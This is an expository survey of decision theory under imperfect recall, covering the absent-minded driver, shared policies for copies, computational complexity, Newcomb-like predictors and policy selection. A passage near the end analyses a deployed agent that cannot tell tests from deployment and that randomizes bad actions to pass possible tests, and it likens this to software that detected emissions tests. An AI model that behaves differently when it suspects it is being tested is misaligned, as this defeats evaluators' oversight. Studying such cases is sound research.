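If Dai's copies didn't see their numbers, a shared policy would be just a probability x of picking A. They would pick different options with probability 2x(1 − x), which is 0 if the policy always picks the same option and reaches its maximum of 1/2 when x = 1/2. At that maximum, each copy would get $5 on average.

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the best-known example of this kind in 1997, the absent-minded driver. A driver on a highway will pass two exits that look the same. Taking the first is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. At an exit, the driver can't tell which one it is and doesn't remember whether there has already been another. If the driver continues with probability q at each exit, the expected payoff is

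4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q²

This is highest at q = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing earns 1 and always exiting earns 0, so the best fixed action earns 1. A driver who could tell the exits apart would earn 4.

In finite-horizon POMDPs and Dec-POMDPs, by contrast, some deterministic policy is always optimal. The driver gains from randomizing because the same rule applies twice on one trip, with a fresh random choice each time. If the driver instead tossed a coin once, before leaving home, to choose between "always exit" and "always continue", the average payoff couldn't exceed 1.

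Planning for such copies can be hard even if they observe nothing. Suppose that two copies each name a point on a graph and win if an edge joins the two points. Two agents with separate policies can always win by agreeing to name the two ends of an edge. A shared policy is a probability distribution over the points. Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus proved in 1965 that the best shared policy wins with probability 1 − 1/k, where k is the size of the largest set of points that are all joined to each other. The copies achieve this by choosing uniformly at random from such a set. If the set has four points, they win 3/4 of the time.

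Finding k is NP-hard, so finding the best shared policy is too. The proof by Vlassis and colleagues about blind controllers uses nearly the same idea, with sets of points that have no edges between them. The problem is hard even if only moderate accuracy is required, since the optimal win rates for k = 49 and k = 50 differ by 0.0004.

The problem is easier if a larger error is allowed. To get within 0.1 of the optimum, the planner only has to find ten mutually joined points or, if there are no such ten, the largest mutually joined set. With 100 points there are about 1.7 × 10^13 sets of ten. For any fixed error the work is polynomial in the number of points, but the exponent grows as the error shrinks.

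### One agent that forgets

Game theorists can also treat the copies as a single agent that acts several times and forgets what it knew. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons to study such agents. Users may run the same source code in many places, and each instance may have no access to what the others have seen. An agent may also have to delete private data after using it. In another example, a recommendation system runs on many phones that are out of contact for a day. If it shows every user the same content, it learns very little, so it does better to randomize on each phone.

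They describe a decision problem as a tree and group decision points that the agent can't tell apart into information sets. The agent has perfect recall if, in every information set, all points follow the same sequence of its own observations and actions. Otherwise it has imperfect recall. It is absent-minded if a single run of the game can pass through the same information set twice, as the driver's trip does. The agent in the coloring game has imperfect recall but is not absent-minded, because the copies never see the same point.

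A policy's expected payoff is a sum over the ways the game can end. Each term is a payoff multiplied by the probabilities of the choices that lead to it. The sum is therefore a polynomial in the agent's probabilities, such as 4q − 3q² for the driver.

*A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) shows that, conversely, every polynomial is the expected payoff of some game. For 3x² + 5xy − 8y² − 1, a random draw first selects one of the four terms with equal probability. If it selects 3x², the agent gets 12 for going left twice in a row at information set X, and 0 otherwise. If it selects 5xy, the agent gets 20 for going left once at X and once at Y, and 0 otherwise. The other terms work the same way. If x and y are the probabilities of going left at X and Y, the expected payoff equals the polynomial.

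This makes planning as hard as solving systems of polynomial equations. Gimbert and colleagues encode a system of quadratic equations as a game whose payoff is minus the sum of the squared errors. The agent can earn at least 0 exactly when the system has a solution with all variables between 0 and 1. For the single equation 2x² = 1, the payoff is −(2x² − 1)², and the best policy goes left with probability √½ (about 0.707). This number is irrational, so here too the exact policy can't serve as a short certificate. The threshold problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ), the class between NP and PSPACE that also arose for memoryless agents facing several possible environments.

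If the agent is not absent-minded, each of its probabilities appears at most once in any product. The payoff is then linear in the probabilities at each information set, so some deterministic policy is optimal and can serve as a certificate. The table gives the complexity of the threshold problem when the input lists the whole tree. For two opposing players, the threshold applies to the payoff the first can guarantee against the second.

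| What players may forget | One player | Two opposing players |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | In P | In P |
| Past observations and actions, without being absent-minded | NP-complete | At least as hard as comparing sums of square roots |
| Anything, including how often they have acted | ∃ℝ-complete | At least as hard as ∃ℝ |

Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved the results for perfect recall in 1992, along with an early NP-hardness result for imperfect recall. The two-player case applies to bridge. Partners share a goal but can't show each other their cards, so each partnership can be modeled as one player with imperfect recall.

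An agent with perfect recall is in the first row even when states are hidden from it. Planning for a POMDP with a fixed horizon is nevertheless PSPACE-complete, because the tree can be exponentially larger than the POMDP's description.

Tewolde and colleagues show that even very shallow trees can be hard. The one-player problem is NP-hard for trees of depth three with three actions per information set and no absent-mindedness. The coloring game has exactly this form, since one random draw is followed by two choices among three colors. The problem is also NP-hard with two actions per set if the depth is four. With absent-mindedness, a single information set is enough. In that case, no algorithm can come within a fraction ε of the possible payoff range in time polynomial in both 1/ε and the input length, unless NP = ZPP. (ZPP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve without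 error and in polynomial time on average.)

### Two ways to reconsider one choice

Because the best policy is hard to find, Tewolde and colleagues also study equilibria, which are policies that the agent would not want to change at any single information set. An absent-minded agent can test this by supposing that it changes only its present action, while its other choices at the same information set still follow the old policy. This fits causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes. The agent can instead suppose that all its choices at that information set change together. This fits evidential decision theory, which also considers what an action indicates about the agent's other choices.

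Suppose two copies with no observations face the payoffs of the matching example for one-shot teams: 10 if both pick A, 6 if both pick B, and 0 otherwise. The first test again accepts the three equilibria "always A", "always B", and "A with probability 3/8". The second test accepts only "always A", because a copy considering a switch from B to A assumes that the other copy switches too.

Equilibria of the first kind are the points where the payoff polynomial satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum, so gradient methods can search for them. Finding one to exponentially high precision is CLS-complete, while finding an equilibrium of the second kind is NP-hard. With only one information set, equilibria of the second kind are exactly the optimal policies, because each must do at least as well as every other policy. Without absent-mindedness, the two kinds of equilibrium are the same.

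With several players who may be absent-minded, a Nash equilibrium may not exist. *Imperfect-Recall Games* reports that deciding whether one exists is ∃ℝ-hard.

### Forgetting that does no harm

Some forgetting doesn't make planning harder. An agent has A-loss recall if it is not absent-minded and any two histories that lead to the same information set first differ in an action the agent took. If such an agent follows a deterministic policy, it would have taken only one of the two actions, so it can work out which history it is in. A planner can therefore treat it as an agent with perfect recall.

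The copies in the coloring game don't have this property. The second copy may see the same point after histories in which the first copy saw different points, and no policy lets it work out which point the first copy saw.

Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, extend the easy class by reordering the agent's actions. For example, a team may have one copy that sees a signal and acts, followed by a second copy that acts without seeing anything. In this order, the second copy has forgotten a signal. But neither copy sees the other's action, so we can put the second copy's action first without changing any payoff. The copy with the signal then acts last and has forgotten only an earlier action, so the new tree has A-loss recall. The planner can try each action for the copy that sees nothing and, for each one, find the other copy's best response to each signal.

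Gimbert and colleagues identify a class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time after such reordering. For games without absent-mindedness, they also give an algorithm that finds the smallest equivalent game with A-loss recall.

### Local optima of a shared policy

Designers often look for a shared policy by adjusting it gradually, for example when they train one neural network to control every member of a team. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, study such searches in teams whose common payoff stays the same if the players swap strategies. They prove that if no small change to the shared policy raises the payoff, then no single player can raise it by changing its own policy, even by a large amount. In the terms used for one-shot teams, every locally optimal shared policy is a person-by-person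 optimum.

If one player could gain by switching to action a, the shared policy is not a local optimum, because the team's expected payoff rises when all the players shift a small enough probability δ toward a. With two players and δ = 0.01, exactly one of them switches because of this shift about 2% of the time, and both do so 0.01% of the time. As δ shrinks, cases where only one player switches increasingly outnumber those where several do, and the team gains on average from these single switches.

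The coloring game shows how limited this guarantee can be. On four mutually joined points, the best shared map wins 5/6 of the time. If one copy keeps that map, the other can't win more often by switching to a different one. But if both can switch, one can always say "red" and the other "blue", and they win every time. Similarly, when designers have trained a shared policy to a local optimum, retraining just one copy can't improve the result, so they have to change at least two.

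The theorem can apply even when players are in different situations. If each is equally likely to start in any position, and the designer chooses the policy before knowing who starts where, the players are interchangeable. Emmons and colleagues also cover partly symmetric teams in which only players of the same type share a policy. If payoffs differ slightly between players, or if the policy is slightly off the local optimum, the result still holds approximately.

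The proof requires that a player can move a little probability onto a single action. A policy that draws a number from a normal distribution, for instance, cannot do this if training only adjusts the mean and spread. The theorem also assumes that players randomize over complete plans, and Emmons and colleagues leave policies that randomize separately at each decision to future work.

### When the equilibrium is unstable

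Emmons and colleagues illustrate the problem of stability with two self-driving taxis. One group of passengers wants to go home and another wants to go to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis take different groups and 1 if they take the same group. Without a way to assign roles, the best shared policy is for each taxi to toss a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average. This is a Nash equilibrium, because if one taxi tosses a coin, the team earns 1.5 on average whichever group the other takes.

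However, if one taxi starts going home with probability 0.6, the other does best to always go to work, which raises the payoff to 1.6. Any small difference between the taxis' policies gives them a reason to make those policies differ more. This can lead them to the team optimum of 2, but only if they don't both react at once. If each notices that the other is likely to go home and switches to work, they earn 1.

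In another version, each group needs both taxis, so the team earns 1 if both taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise. Tossing coins is still an equilibrium, but it earns only 0.5, the lowest payoff of any shared policy. A shared policy can therefore be an equilibrium without being a local optimum.

Emmons and colleagues prove that, in games they call non-degenerate, a locally optimal shared policy stays locally optimal when the players can change their policies in different ways if and only if it is deterministic. Non-degeneracy rules out games in which randomizing makes no difference or in which two or more players are indifferent between their action and another. Dai's two versions fit this result. With numbers, "A on 1, B on 2" is deterministic, and a copy that departs from it alone lowers the chance of winning. Without numbers, the copies have to toss coins, and their shared policy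 is unstable in the same way as the taxis' policy.

A stable policy can still fall short of the team optimum. Suppose a team of ten robots earns a reward of 1 if they all choose a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. Any other combination earns 0. Robots with a shared policy could try for the higher reward by each choosing b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, but exactly one of them would choose b only 39% of the time. The best shared policy is always to choose a, and it is stable.

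To see how common instability is, Emmons and colleagues generated games with two to five players and two to five actions, 100 for each combination. They searched for the best shared policy with ten runs of a standard local optimizer and ten runs of a model of how populations evolve strategies. The best policy they found was unstable in 36% to 60% of games with random payoffs, depending on the numbers of players and actions. It was always stable in games whose highest payoffs came when all players chose the same action.

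In small random games, a single run found the best known policy between 24% and 93% of the time, depending on the game. With ten runs, at least one found it at least 87% of the time. These figures may overstate success, because the best known policy was the best of 20 attempts, not a proven optimum.

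## Choosing a whole policy or one action at a time

In the coloring game, a copy can't choose its answer to one observation separately, because its payoff also depends on how the same policy answers another observation. A single agent that forgets nothing usually doesn't have this problem. It can wait for an observation, choose the best action for that case alone, and do as well as if it had chosen a complete policy in advance.

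### Why both methods agree for one agent

Suppose an agent can buy a used machine that works with probability 1/2. Buying gains 10 points if the machine works and loses 10 if it doesn't. The agent can first pay 1 point for a test that gives the right result 80% of the time. Each result has probability 1/2, so testing is worth

−1 + ½ · (gain from the action after a pass) + ½ · (gain from the action after a fail)

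After a pass, buying is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. After a fail, it is worth −6. Walking away is always worth 0. The action chosen after one result doesn't affect the value after the other, so a planner that compares all four ways of assigning actions to results makes the same choices as an agent that waits for the result. Both buy after a pass and walk away after a fail, which makes testing worth 2 points. Without a test, both actions are worth 0, so the agent should test first.

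The same argument works for any number of steps. A policy's expected reward is a sum over the histories the agent might reach, weighted by their probabilities. Because the agent remembers everything, its choices after one history don't affect the reward it can expect after a history that doesn't follow from it. Suppose the agent could gain 3 more points after some history that it reaches with probability 0.1. Changing its plan from there on would raise the total by 0.3, so the old policy was not optimal. Conversely, if the plan is the best one for each history at which the agent first acts, the expected reward is as large as possible.

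Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, call a policy time consistent if the agent never reaches a point where it would prefer a different plan for the rest of the problem. They say it is well known that, with perfect recall, a policy is optimal if and only if it is time consistent.

The agent has to reconsider its whole remaining plan, not just the next action. Suppose its policy is to walk away without testing and, if it did test, to walk away after either result. Changing only the first action would lose 1 point, because the agent would ignore the test result. Changing the first and later actions together would gain 2 points. Backward induction avoids this problem by finding the best last actions before the earlier ones.

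Waiting for an observation saves the agent from planning for histories that did not occur, but the next action can still be hard to compute. In the formula game with an opening move, finding the first action alone is PSPACE-hard. The amount saved depends on how much the agent has observed. With two possible observations at each step and T = 10, a complete policy has 1,023 entries, and the agent has to consider all of them before its first action. Before its sixth action, it has to consider only the 31 histories that are still possible. The saving is greatest when the agent learns a lot before it first acts. If it sees a 20-bit reading and then acts once, it computes one entry instead of about a million.

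### When the agent forgets

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, gives an example in which the agreement fails because the agent forgets. The agent can stop immediately for 3 points or take a gamble. If it gambles, it sees which side, left or right, is picked at random, and can then exit with 2 points or continue. If it continues, it forgets the side and has to name it. A correct answer earns 5 points for left and 6 for right, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

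The best policy is to gamble, exit after seeing left, continue after seeing right, and answer "right". This earns 4 points on average. An agent that has just seen left would prefer to continue and answer "left" for 5 points. But the policy has only one entry for the final answer, so it must give the same answer whether the agent saw left or right.

Checking one action at a time also fails to rule out a worse policy, which is to continue after left, exit after right, and answer "left". This policy earns 3.5 points, and no change to a single action improves it.

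When the absent-minded driver reconsiders at an exit, the result depends on what the driver assumes about the other exit. The best policy continues with probability 2/3, and a driver following it is 60% sure of being at the first exit whenever one appears. If the driver then chooses a new probability for this exit and any later one, continuing with probability 1/3 seems best. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the only policy the driver would not change when reconsidering this way continues with probability 4/9. Its average payoff is 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the best policy.

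If the driver instead treats the choice at the other exit as fixed, as causal decision theory does, exiting and continuing are both worth 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the best policy. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal policy passes this test.

### Counterfactual mugging

The agreement can also fail when a payoff depends on what the agent would have done after a different observation. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes such a case. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on tails.

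| Policy when asked | Tails | Heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that chooses a complete map picks the first row. An agent that waits until it sees tails refuses, because paying would then lose $100 and gain nothing. The two methods give different answers because the entry for tails now affects both terms of the average. LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* notes that updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal to choose the whole map, prescribes paying.

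Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If its predictions are right with probability p, paying earns 5,000p − 50 on average and refusing earns 5,000(1 − p), so paying is better whenever p is above 0.505.

This problem has only two maps to compare, but larger versions can be hard. Suppose the payoff after each observation depends on the agent's action and on what it would have done after certain other observations. The coloring game has this form if a predictor replaces the second copy, so finding the best map in such problems is NP-hard, even though the agent acts only once.

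However, the agent may still be able to ignore most of the observations it didn't receive. We can link two observations whenever some payoff depends on the actions for both. The expected payoff then splits into separate sums for groups with no links between them. If a million observations fall into groups of ten and there are three actions, an agent that sees one observation only has to compare the 59,049 maps from its own group's observations to actions. This doesn't reduce its expected payoff, provided that it knows where the links are. If the links within a group form no loops, dynamic programming is even faster because it considers only nine pairs of actions per link.

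### Predictors as extra runs

A planner can often replace a predictor with a second run of the agent's policy. Suppose that if the coin lands heads, Omega runs the agent's program on the input "The coin landed tails. Please pay $100," and pays the agent if the program outputs a decision to pay. If the coin lands tails, the program receives the same input, but the request is real.

An agent that gets this input can't tell which case it is in, and both are equally likely, so paying is worth ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950. This equals the value of the paying map. The problem is now an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state includes whether the run is real. The agent acts only once in each case, so it has nothing to forget, and the agreement theorem applies again.

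In Newcomb's problem, the policy runs twice in the same case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the usual version. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor runs the agent's program, the same input occurs once in the prediction and once in reality, so the agent is absent-minded like the driver. An agent that takes only the opaque box with probability q earns

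1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q)

on average, which is highest at q = 1.

This way of modeling a predictor is legitimate only if the prediction depends on the policy. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) ensures this by storing a copy of the learning program inside the environment. The environment trains the copy in the same way as the real agent and checks, for example, what it would do if all past rewards had been zero. A predictor that relies only on the agent's reputation would make the same prediction even if the agent adopted a new policy, so the planner should treat that prediction as part of the hidden state. Approximate copies fall between these cases, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) identifies them as a source of difficulty in problems like Newcomb's.

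The agent must also be unable to tell the simulated input from the real one. Otherwise its policy can specify a different action for each, as with the Volkswagen software that detected emissions tests.

Any random choices in the two runs must be independent. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) notes that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor instead forecasts the actual action with a fixed accuracy. The expected reward then depends only on the action, so an ordinary MDP can model the problem. With 99% accuracy, taking one box yields $990,000 on average and taking both yields $11,000.

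Finally, with a fixed number of runs, the expected payoff is always a polynomial in the policy's probabilities. Suppose a predictor reads the agent's probability q of taking one box from its code and fills the opaque box only if q is above 0.95. The agent then earns more as q falls toward 0.95, but loses nearly all of its payoff at 0.95 itself, so there is no best policy. Polynomials are continuous, so no finite number of runs can reproduce this jump. Bell and colleagues point out that a predictor may be unable to extract exact probabilities from code but can always estimate them by sampling. A predictor that fills the box if the agent takes one box in at least 95 of 100 sample runs fits the model.

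### Learning the value of each action

Bell and colleagues study what happens when a standard reinforcement learning program faces such predictors. The program estimates the value of each action from the rewards it has received and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. They model the problem as a Newcomblike decision process, an MDP in which rewards and transitions may also depend on the agent's policy.

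In one version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 points if the program is predicted to take only that box, and the other box always contains 5. If the program nearly always takes only the opaque box, it earns about 10. When it occasionally tries taking both, it earns about 15, because the prediction depends on its usual behavior. It therefore takes both boxes more and more often, and its average reward falls toward 5.

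They prove that if the learner's policy converges, it must converge to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that uses only actions that are best given the predictions the policy itself produces. The theorem assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually stops choosing actions that look worse. Always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy in this problem, although always taking one box earns twice as much.

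The extra run shows that the learner ignores how its policy affects the predictions. If q is the probability of taking one box, the average reward is 5 + 5q, so a method that measured how this average changes with q would raise q to 1. The learner compares only the rewards of its real actions, and a change in the predictions raises or lowers both estimates equally.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent chooses between two cities and earns 10 points if Death, who predicts its policy, goes to the other one. The best policy is a fair coin toss, which is also the only ratifiable policy. But a learner that always favors the action with the higher estimated value never tosses a fair coin. In simulations of a similar problem, learners that gradually reduced their randomness reached the best policy if they did so slowly enough. Bell and colleagues construct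 a problem with three actions in which such learners almost surely never converge, although a ratifiable policy exists.

A learner can avoid these failures by estimating the value of whole policies instead of actions. It then finds the best policy among those it considers, but there may be far too many policies to try.

### Cheaper ways to choose a policy

When payoffs link different observations, the main obstacle is usually finding the best policy, rather than writing, evaluating or following one. The simplest remedy is to consider only a short list of policies. A planner with 100 candidates needs only 100 evaluations, though each evaluation takes as much work as before. The result is only as good as the best policy on the list. In the coloring game on a graph with 1,000 edges, the best of 100 random maps wins about 70% of the time, even if some other map always wins.

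A planner can also restrict the form of the policy. *Predictable Exploration* suggests that an agent could gain a lot by making its policy depend on a small number of key beliefs, but leaves open how to choose them. With three yes-or-no beliefs and three actions, a policy has eight entries, so there are 6,561 possible policies. Such policies are easier to find, write and follow, but the agent loses any advantage that depends on distinguishing situations in which those beliefs are the same. A restriction has to be this severe to make the search easy, since finding the best memoryless policy for a POMDP is still NP-complete.

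Local search keeps all the policies but gives up the guarantee of finding the best one. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, apply it to agents that can't tell tests from reality. In one example, a deployed agent earns 10 points for a bad action and 1 for a good one. Before deployment, a tester may run it up to twice, each time with probability 4/5, and a bad action in a test ends the game with 0 points. If the agent acts well with probability g, it earns

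(10 − 9g)(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)

on average. The maximum is 2.43, at g = 0.55. Always acting badly earns 2, and a small increase in g from 0 lowers the payoff, so a local search that starts with g below about 0.02 ends there.

Tewolde and colleagues tested several search methods on 61 problems. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees a global optimum if it finishes, finished on only 28% of them. The local methods handled trees with millions of nodes, partly because they can compute how a small change to each entry affects the result in time proportional to the size of the tree. Regret matching, which shifts probability toward actions that would have done better so far, was among the most successful.

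On the problems for which Tewolde and colleagues report detailed results, the local methods found the global optimum whenever Gurobi finished and identified it. They did worse than Gurobi on some problems where it had not finished. On one random tree with about 35,000 nodes, Gurobi had found a policy worth 1.00 when time ran out, while two versions of regret matching stopped at 0.92. Tewolde and colleagues also construct a case in which all their local methods do arbitrarily badly compared with the optimum.

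### Choosing early

The agent's own calculations can also act as observations. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant binary digit of π. An agent that computes the digit before choosing a policy knows whether Omega will ask it to pay, and may therefore refuse. To choose as if it didn't know the digit, it has to choose before finishing the calculation.

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski (2017) proposes a way to choose a whole policy using a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. An agent with time for n steps runs the inductor for a much smaller number of steps, f(n), and uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the inductor's probabilities after all n steps and returns an action. If f(n) = log₂ n, an agent with time for a million steps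 would choose its policy after about 20 steps.

If the digit is too hard to compute in f(n) steps, the inductor should eventually treat it like a coin toss, and the agent chooses to pay. If the digit is easier, the agent already knows it. If f grows more slowly, the agent also pays on easier digits, but it has to choose using less reliable probabilities. Demski offers no principle for choosing f. In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could use its probabilities after f(f(n)) steps to decide how to use the ones after f(n). If f is the logarithm and n is a million, the agent would make that first choice after about four steps.

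The method also works for a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out what the predictor will do. If the agent chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to reproduce the choice, it does best to commit to taking one box.

The list of candidate policies must grow slowly too. When an agent compares rough estimates of the value of many policies, the highest estimate is likely to be too high, so the policy that looks best may be poor.

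Choosing early reduces the computation needed to find a policy, and following the policy may require only comparing a few probabilities. The agent relies on an early estimate instead of an exact evaluation. The good results Demski describes hold only in the limit as n grows, so for any particular n the chosen policy may be far from optimal.

In a problem called Troll Bridge, the method probably fails even in the limit. A troll destroys a bridge if the agent crosses it as an experiment, but crossing for any other reason is safe and worthwhile. Demski sketches a proof, which he had not checked in detail, that the agent eventually concludes that crossing is bad and then crosses only as an experiment. A slower f delays this but does not prevent it.

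An agent that uses the method to choose one policy for a long series of decisions is also committed to that policy. Later thinking about which policy is best can help the agent only if the policy it chose already includes a way to use that thinking.
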